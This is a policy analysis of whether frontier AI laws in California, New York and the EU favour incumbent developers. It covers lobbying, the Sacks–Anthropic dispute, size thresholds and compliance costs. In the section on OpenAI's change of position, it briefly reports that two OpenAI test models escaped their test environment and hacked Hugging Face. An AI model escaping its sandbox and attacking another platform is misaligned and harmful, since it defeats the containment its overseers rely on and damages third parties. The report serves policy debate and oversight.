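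The same article describes two new super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Meta set up Meta California, while Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future. Transformer says both aim to discourage AI regulation. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, according to a New York Times report cited in *California’s newly signed AI law*.

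Such pledges fit the prediction about companies that want to avoid regulation. They are weaker evidence about SB 53 itself, because the money supports politicians friendly to the industry on many issues. The $200 million also excludes spending by supporters of regulation. Brockman's backing of a super PAC makes OpenAI's later support for state laws harder to interpret, although it is not the same as a decision by the company.

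### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's answers

The public argument about Anthropic's motives began on October 13, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the essay argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, and that society had to face the danger before it could learn to control the technology.

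David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch (2025) reported on October 14 in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing", because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and that it would prefer a single federal standard. On X he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He compared transparency reports to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that without them governments might later overreact, as he thought they had with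 nuclear power. Gizmodo quotes his reply to Sacks, in which he said that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard.

Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, soon joined in and called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks then broadened his complaint, saying the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California, 404 Media reported. He was accusing Anthropic of political motives, which is different from accusing it of wanting to exclude competitors.

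Anthropic's chief executive answered on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and "proposed an early version of it". He defended the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1, arguing that the ban offered no federal rules in their place. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

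Amodei's point about the exemption answers Sacks well, and the July committee analysis supports it. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want more start-ups that pay to build products on Claude and fewer that train competing frontier models.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is hard to reconcile with the history of these bills. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after legislators had removed the bill's audit requirement, and said the bill would "formalize practices" the company already followed.

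Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it could easily obey, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. SB 53 does not fit this description, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also had safety frameworks before it passed.

### What experts expected in 2024

Before either law existed, the lead researcher for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* asked AI policy experts how companies were trying to influence American regulation. The 17 anonymous interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. The research team chose them for their expertise and availability, and did not contact anyone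 then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Interviewees first described the public goals of AI regulation and what companies wanted from it. They then looked at a list of ways industries influence policy and picked those they thought mattered most in AI. The list may have prompted some answers. Thirteen interviewees named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten named influence through universities, for example by funding research. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

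Only three people discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them gave reasons to doubt it. An executive at a think tank said that developers were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not turned AI into a successful business. An economist said that such barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new compliance costs while forcing competitors to meet the same standard.

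The staffer's description closely matches what Anthropic did eighteen months later. The think tank executive's reason for doubt no longer holds. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so the company now had a business to protect. The economist's point is still persuasive, because SB 53 adds little to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

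Some interviewees said that large companies can have more say than others in what trade associations do. If so, a company could publicly stay silent or sound supportive while its association fought a bill. OpenAI and Meta both welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it, but the public record does not show what either wanted trade associations to do.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence for the barrier prediction. In July, two models OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI disclosed this, though SB 53 did not require it to. The July 2025 draft of the bill might have required a report, because it covered losses of control that caused a loss of property.

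On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, asked Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, about motive. Kimura thought such duties could create a "moat" around established companies if extended to smaller developers, who would have to pay for more staff and monitoring. He added that the protections might also be necessary.

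OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a legal duty to adopt these safeguards, because it had already begun paying for them and the duty would raise its costs less than those of a developer that had not. But it had also just learned that its models could attack another company before they were released, and it had a damaged reputation to repair. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, welcomed the specific request but called OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny".

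### Which prediction fits

Most of the industry's actions up to the end of 2025 fit the prediction about companies that want to avoid regulation. The trade associations asked for lighter duties and got some of them. OpenAI fought SB 1047 and then sought a way around state rules, while Meta and Andreessen Horowitz spent money to support politicians who favoured the industry. The main exception is the associations' objection to size thresholds. Google did too little in its own name to be evidence for either prediction.

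Anthropic fits neither prediction well. It endorsed SB 53, which a company seeking freedom from regulation would not have done, but it also proposed exempting small developers, who would be the first kept out if the aim were a barrier to rivals. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) did ask for greater detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have powers to update the rules. It also criticised SB 1047 for its "prescriptive technical mandates", which would have cost rivals more than SB 53's requirements.

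Anthropic's stated reason suggests another explanation. It wrote that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise said that SB 53 created "a level playing field" by codifying voluntary commitments. Such a law protects a company that spends heavily on safety from large competitors that spend less, so Anthropic could gain from it even if it deterred no new entrants.

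None of this settles what Anthropic or OpenAI intended. A company could want its competitors to take precautions because it feared catastrophic misuse or because it wanted to raise their costs. Anthropic may have supported the exemption because it cared about small developers, or because a bill without one would have been harder to pass after the veto of SB 1047. Legislators also had their own reasons for the final text. Internal estimates of competitors' compliance costs would be better evidence of the companies' motives than their public statements.

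In July 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities, according to Quartz (2026). As Quartz describes it, the exemption depends on what a model can do, so a start-up that caught up with the leading companies would have to pay for the same tests as they do. This proposal is closer than SB 53 to what a company trying to keep out competitors would request, but someone worried about dangerous models would also want it, since a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large one's.

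## Which developers do the size thresholds exempt?

Defenders of these laws first answer the entrenchment argument by pointing to the companies the laws exempt. Anthropic, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies. California's legislature stated the same aim in its findings, calling for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The thresholds, and what counts towards them, determine whether the exemption covers the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

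### California's two thresholds

Under California's statute, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic operations). It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table shows what the statute requires of each group, based on AGORA's copy of the text.

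| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Publish contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
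| Risk from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No extra duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or its management | Make no such claim about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
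| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company that exceeds only the revenue threshold has no duties. One that exceeds only the computing threshold has the duties in the middle column, most of which are light. The transparency report, for example, contains facts that a company would normally put on its website when it launches a product.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law without risking a fine under it. The whistleblower rules are easier to enforce against smaller developers, because a safety employee who suffers retaliation can seek an injunction against a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees. The act also leaves remedies under other laws in place.

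New York copied both thresholds. Like California's, its law reserves the heaviest duties, and civil enforcement, for large frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's amended text exempts the state's universities when they do academic research, and California's law has no such exemption.

The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, but not money from investors. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in the spring does not face the heavier duties until the following January.

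New York's original act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That test would have included a laboratory that spent heavily before it earned anything, which the revenue test exempts from the main duties.

### Europe's lower line

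The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is not among the most advanced, but the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from these duties.

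The Code of Practice makes some concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises and to small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies just above that size. According to the European Commission's text, the Code may exempt them from some reporting. They can make one board member mainly responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would need a committee, and rely on periodic board reviews instead of an internal audit function. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added small mid-caps to the companies that the Act's support measures focus on.

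These concessions mostly simplify management. The Code still requires small firms to run rigorous, state-of-the-art tests, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. ACT, The App Association, a trade group, argued that a draft of the Code promised proportionate treatment in its opening principles but held smaller companies to the same standards as major developers in its detailed provisions.

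One of the Code's exemptions may favour incumbents. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. But the signatory must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know its own models well enough, so an incumbent can compare a minor release with its last one. An entrant with no earlier model would need full information about another developer's model, which the makers of closed models are unlikely to share. The entrant might be able to use an open model instead, if the model is capable enough and its developer has published enough about it.

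### Four cases

The most likely challenger to the leading companies is a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. Suppose such a laboratory has raised $2 billion, earns $20 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In California and New York it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework and faces no civil penalty under either act. If it keeps the model in-house, it does not need a transparency report either, although it must still report critical safety incidents. If it sells the model in Europe, however, it must meet all the European duties for systemic risk. The American laws therefore do little to deter this entrant, while the European rules could be expensive to comply with before it has many customers.

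A rich company can also be exempt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the oil company Aramco trained its Metabrain model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B with 1.8 × 10^25. Both companies have revenue far above $500 million, but neither model would make its developer a frontier developer in California. Both models exceed the European threshold. So a large company from another industry can enter the AI market without any duties under SB 53, as long as it keeps its models below the law's compute threshold.

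California's text is unclear about whether it covers a startup that fine-tunes another firm's open model, or trains it further for its own purposes. Suppose the original developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the startup adds 10^24. The startup's version is a frontier model, because that definition counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, for a total of 2.01 × 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and the startup has used only 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

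The more natural reading exempts the startup, which fits the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies. A lawyer could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule for adding up compute. The startup has little at stake, since on either reading it would owe light duties at most and face no civil penalty under the act. The stricter reading would matter more to a bank with over $500 million in revenue that fine-tunes the same model, because the bank would have to write and follow a safety framework.

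Other rules avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The vetoed SB 1047 covered a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. The startup's 10^24 FLOP is below all three thresholds.

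New York's governor seems to have expected a model's original developer to keep reporting incidents after someone else modifies the model. Her memo approving the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report when an unaffiliated company has modified the model.

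A startup loses the exemption if a large company controls it. California counts the revenue of any company that controls the startup, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. If such a startup trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it must meet the full duties even if it has no sales. This stops a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its frontier models into a small subsidiary.

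The statute doesn't define control, so a large minority investment could lead to disputes over whether the investor controls the developer. The rule could also cover a small startup. If an investment fund controls both the startup and a retailer with $600 million in sales, the startup is a large frontier developer once it passes the computing threshold.

### How many developers the laws cover in 2026

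There is no official count of the developers that the American laws cover. California does not require developers to register. Under a provision that takes effect in January 2027, New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

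By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, including startups such as Mistral and Inflection. Only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch gave no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two may have exceeded 10^26.

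Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure could be as low as 10 if investment stalls or as high as 80 if it booms. The projection treats all versions built on one training run as a single model, but a leading company may train several models. If each developer had trained two or three, the 30 models would come from 10 to 15 developers.

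Not all of those would be large frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the most likely to qualify. All five published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company has passed both thresholds, but these companies' actions suggest that the full duties apply to at least a handful of firms.

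The group with only light duties is probably also small, because few companies can afford such a large training run before they have much revenue. Epoch reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and estimates that it took about a third of 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run at California's threshold would have cost about $100 million in 2025. That cost is a far higher barrier for most startups than SB 53 is. If the legislature funds the work, the act also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power.

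### What happens as the thresholds age

A fixed computing threshold covers more companies as computing power gets cheaper and investment grows. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes this point about SB 53, which requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. In February 2025, the 10^26 threshold was about 22 percent of Grok-3's estimated training compute. Epoch's median projection is that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold each year. Two years of such growth from Grok-3's level would reduce the threshold to about 1 percent of the largest run. Epoch expects about 235 notable models to exceed the threshold by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528.

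Growth on this scale would change who has to comply in California, but it would not impose the main duties on many startups. A company that passes the computing threshold because chips have become cheaper still needs more than $500 million in revenue before it has to have a safety framework. Startups that pass the threshold would therefore have only the light duties, and the companies newly subject to the full duties would be large ones that train models well behind the frontier.

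The revenue threshold also becomes stricter over time, because the statute doesn't adjust it for inflation. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $500 million would buy in ten years what about $372 million buys now. A successful company's own growth has a much larger effect on when it reaches the threshold. If it has revenue of $60 million and doubles its sales every year, it passes $500 million in a little over three years. By then it has a substantial business to pay for compliance, so the threshold is easier on an entrant than a duty that begins with its first large training run. A company with thin profit margins might still find compliance hard to afford.

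Europe's threshold could become a greater problem for entrants, since crossing it brings the full duties whatever the company earns. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the European Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, or explore tests based partly on capabilities.

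If the Commission does none of this, small firms well behind the leaders will have to meet a standard written for the leaders. Many could argue convincingly that their models are not among the most advanced. But each would have to prepare the argument and wait for an answer, which would be harder for a company with no legal department than for an incumbent.

### The risk that the exemptions leave uncovered

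Other critics object that exempting small developers leaves dangerous models outside the law. Governor Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that "any framework for effectively regulating AI needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

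A year later Newsom signed SB 53, although his warning about smaller models applies to it too. The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds the revenue test for its main duties. His decisions to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53 are easier to reconcile if a rough threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires disclosure than in one with stricter demands.

The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. For now, the statute encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it. Its whistleblower protections do extend to those smaller models, but the act does not protect employees of companies that have never trained a frontier model.

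The objection grows stronger as developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI tested a method that estimates training compute from benchmark scores. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, so the model scored like one with nearly five times its training compute. This is only suggestive, because the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training compute thresholds also don't count the extra computing power that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use to improve their answers while working on a question.

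A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's law has no explicit rule on distillation, and New York dropped its own when it adopted California's definitions. A company could therefore distil a capable model with far less than 10^26 FLOP and have no duties under either law, unless regulators also counted the computing used to train the larger model.

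Lowering the thresholds would cover more of this risk but impose costs on the entrants that the exemptions protect. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a capability-based exemption in July 2026, and the European Commission can already designate capable models below its computing threshold.

Capability is harder to use as a threshold, though, because a developer can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. SB 53 tells the state agency that reviews its definitions to consider whether companies can work out in advance if the law covers them. Companies can do this with a computing threshold, because they can estimate computing power before training begins. With a capability threshold, a small developer would have to pay for some of the tests to learn whether it was exempt. The EU's combination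 avoids much of that cost, because most developers can rely on the computing figure and the Commission needs to examine only the exceptions, but it depends on the Commission noticing a dangerous small model in time.

### Pressure from customers and investors

An exempt company might still have to adopt a safety framework if its customers, investors or insurers demand one. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could ask both for the safety documents that the law requires from only one of them. Insurers could use the same documents to set premiums. If such demands became common, the exemption would save a startup less than it appears to.

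There is little public evidence that customers, investors or insurers are pressing exempt developers to meet SB 53's standards. Some companies on METR's list, including Magic and Cohere, published safety policies with no clear legal duty to do so. Many of these policies followed the Seoul commitments, which makes them weak evidence of customer pressure, and they can't show pressure created by SB 53 because they were published before it took effect. Supply contracts, investment terms or insurance applications that require exempt developers to meet the law's standards would be better evidence.

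European law puts more certain pressure on developers. A laboratory with a model above 10^25 FLOP may be exempt from California's main duties, but if it sells the model in the EU, it must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not it signs the Code. If it signs, it also needs a more detailed safety framework than California requires of large companies. The American exemption then saves it only the work of adapting and publishing its European documents and some reporting to the states.

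## What does compliance cost a smaller developer?

Companies have published very little about what they spend to comply with frontier AI laws. The public figures are forecasts, mostly for bills or proposals that differ from the laws that passed, and some come from people arguing for or against regulation. But in every forecast, the paperwork costs far less than training a frontier model.

### Estimates for American rules

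While New York's legislature was debating the RAISE Act, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticised the bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so first-year compliance would take the equivalent of about half to one and a third full-time employees.

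Rinehart had tried the method three months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at regulated companies, then compared their answers with official estimates. One test case was a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024). A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its security and the results of any red-teaming. The rule did not require any tests, so the official estimate covers only reporting.

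The bureau expected complying with the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. The bureau didn't explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours or convert them into dollars. It also skipped the usual analysis of the effect on small businesses, because it believed every company above the thresholds was a well-resourced technology company.

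For the Commerce rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded from all his tests that officials may systematically underestimate compliance costs. The estimates for this rule give that conclusion little support, since ChatGPT's was below the official figure and Grok's was only slightly above it. Claude's was much higher, but close to what the official total implies for five companies.

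Nobody has checked the models' estimates against what companies really spend, which is the method's main weakness. Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the records it would need are private. Rinehart calls the estimates a "gut check" and says they are not definitive.

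The RAISE Act estimate also predates the legislature's changes to the bill. The June 2025 version required testing procedures and regular outside audits, and it banned the deployment of unreasonably risky models. The amended law, which takes effect in 2027, drops all three provisions but adds some filing duties, so Rinehart's range is probably too high for it.

Official estimates are also unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates. According to Rinehart, it found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Three trade groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours for its AI rule was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, but her firm does not train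 frontier models.

The California legislature's fiscal analyses of SB 53 estimate costs to the state but not to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight posts and outside consultants. Planning the public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated these figures for the final bill, even though legislators had by then removed the audits and made a different agency responsible for incident reports.

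The same Senate analysis quotes the bill's supporters, who called the new requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This is plausible for a company that already has a safety framework, but it doesn't help estimate the cost for an entrant that has to start from nothing.

### Estimates for Europe

The European Commission does not appear to have published a compliance estimate for general-purpose models. Its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated the cost of the duties on high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The estimate was €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation and about €330,000 for a quality management system. For comparison, the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

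The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The nonprofit priced the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, which were the strictest under negotiation at the time. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it expected a company to spend about €644,000 on internal testing, €410,000 on outside evaluation, and €360,000 on documentation and quality management, or about €1.4 million in total.

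For a model trained with a hundredth as much computing power, the total cost of compliance was still about €820,000. The estimated investment needed to build the model fell much further, from €2 billion to €61 million. Compliance therefore cost 0.07 percent of the investment in the larger model and 1.34 percent in the smaller one. Because most of the cost is fixed, it is a larger share of a smaller investment, as expected under the entrenchment argument.

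Compliance may take more than 0.07 percent of an entrant's investment. The Future Society based that figure on the full price of the chips and other hardware, but an entrant may be able to rent computing power instead. Compliance would cost about 1.5 percent of the roughly $100 million that a 10^26 FLOP training run cost in 2025.

The Future Society based what it called "back-of-the-envelope calculations" on expert interviews, public information and the costs of similar checks in other industries. It assumed that a company would need five extra full-time staff for three months to test the smallest model, and for longer to test larger ones. It used San Francisco salaries and allowed for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first, both of which raise the estimate.

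A more important assumption for entrants is that the five extra staff would join an existing red team, so the estimate leaves out the cost of creating one. It also leaves out most security spending and predates the final AI Act and the Code of Practice. It is therefore a poor guide to what the Code would cost a new signatory.

The Future Society argued for stricter rules and Rinehart for lighter ones, but both estimated that compliance would take the work of no more than a few employees. This agreement makes it less likely that either side's politics explains the low estimates. Both could still be wrong, because neither had access to a company's accounts.

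### What a company must do and what it may choose to do

Most of the hours that Rinehart counts, and all of those that the Commerce Department counts, are for paperwork, which means writing the safety framework, publishing reports, notifying the state and paying lawyers to check the documents. It can cost far more to do the work that the documents describe, which is testing models, protecting their weights and employing people who know how to do both. OpenAI reported a "great cost" of this kind for its new safeguards but gave no figure.

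California and New York require developers to write a safety framework but let them decide much of what it contains. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue could write a framework in which its own staff run a short series of tests before each release. It would then have to run those tests and publish a summary of the results, but it would not have to match the testing programme of OpenAI or Anthropic.

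A company can save only so much money this way, because it faces penalties for making false statements and for breaking its own framework. It can't describe weak security as strong, although, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can still spend little on safety if it is honest about how little it does, and pressure to do more then has to come from customers, investors and the public.

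This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out, so a cautious lawyer would advise a new entrant to keep its framework modest. That makes the law cheaper for entrants to comply with and less effective at reducing risk.

Paperwork costs in New York could rise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law "as needed", while California did not give its agency such broad power. The law firm thinks the department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, may seek a leading role in AI too.

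In Europe, where much more of the substance is compulsory, an entrant can't save much by writing a modest framework.

### A worked example

Suppose three companies have annual revenue of $50 million, just over $500 million, and $20 billion. Each spends $100 million a year training one new model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, and none has a safety framework yet.

The two larger companies have the full duties in California and New York, so Rinehart's range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours is a reasonable starting point for their first year. The smallest company has only the light duties, mainly a short transparency report and a way to report incidents. For these, 40 to 200 hours seems enough, but that range is an assumption, not a published estimate.

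The cost of an hour of compliance work depends on who does it. The low rate here is $56.40, the average that economists working for California used for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers when they estimated the cost of a privacy rule. The high rate is $395, which Rinehart gives as the market rate for a type of software engineer on contract. It is used here as a proxy for the rates of outside lawyers and consultants. California's Department of Justice expected its eight posts to cost about $250,000 each, including consultants. That is roughly $120 an hour, which falls between the two rates.

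| | $50 million in revenue | Just over $500 million | $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Light | Full | Full |
| Hours in the first year | 40 to 200 | 1,070 to 2,810 | 1,070 to 2,810 |
| Cost of paperwork | $2,300 to $79,000 | $60,000 to $1.1 million | $60,000 to $1.1 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.005% to 0.16% | 0.01% to 0.22% | 0.0003% to 0.006% |
| Share of a $100 million training run | 0.002% to 0.08% | 0.06% to 1.1% | 0.06% to 1.1% |

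Compliance costs are highest relative to revenue for a company just over the threshold, at up to 0.22 percent. That is 40 times the largest company's share, so the law favours larger companies, but the amount is too small to decide whether a company enters the market. Passing the threshold adds at most about $1 million in paperwork, which gives a company with $500 million in sales little reason to stop growing. In later years the paperwork would cost no more than about $630,000, based on the top of Rinehart's range.

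The exemption lowers the most the smallest company could spend on paperwork from 2.2 percent of its revenue to 0.16 percent. Even 2.2 percent would probably not deter investors willing to pay $100 million for one training run.

The result changes if compliance also requires substantive safety work. Suppose the company just over the threshold also hires ten testing and security specialists, at $500,000 a year each including overheads. The extra $5 million is 1 percent of its revenue and 5 percent of the cost of its training run. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the same team would cost 0.025 percent of revenue, and it probably employs such people already.

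The $50 million company would have to spend 10 percent of its revenue on the same team, but neither American state requires it to. If it sells its model in Europe, the duties there apply whatever its revenue. If a legal cost keeps a small developer out of the market, it is therefore more likely to be the cost of testing and security in Europe than of paperwork in America.

### What the example leaves out

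Specialist staff are expensive, and an entrant may struggle to hire them at any price. In 2023 The Future Society found Anthropic advertising a job on its red team with a salary equivalent to about €425,000. A new laboratory has to compete with such offers or pay consultants. Rinehart criticises official estimates for assuming that companies do the work in-house, because many small businesses will have to hire specialised firms. A risk assessment under California's privacy rule costs $17,760 at the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, compared with the official estimate of $6,768. The table applies the same hourly rates to every company, so it may understate small companies' disadvantage.

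Delay could cost more than all the paperwork. Suppose the company just over the threshold expects a new model to bring in another $100 million a year. If it releases the model four weeks late, it postpones about $7.7 million in sales, seven times the highest estimate for its paperwork. It may recover some of those sales later, or lose customers for good if a competitor releases a similar model first. California and New York impose no waiting period, since a developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release. In Europe, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, which could delay a release unless the company tests the model while preparing for the launch.

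The two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a developer can write each document once and use it to comply with both laws.

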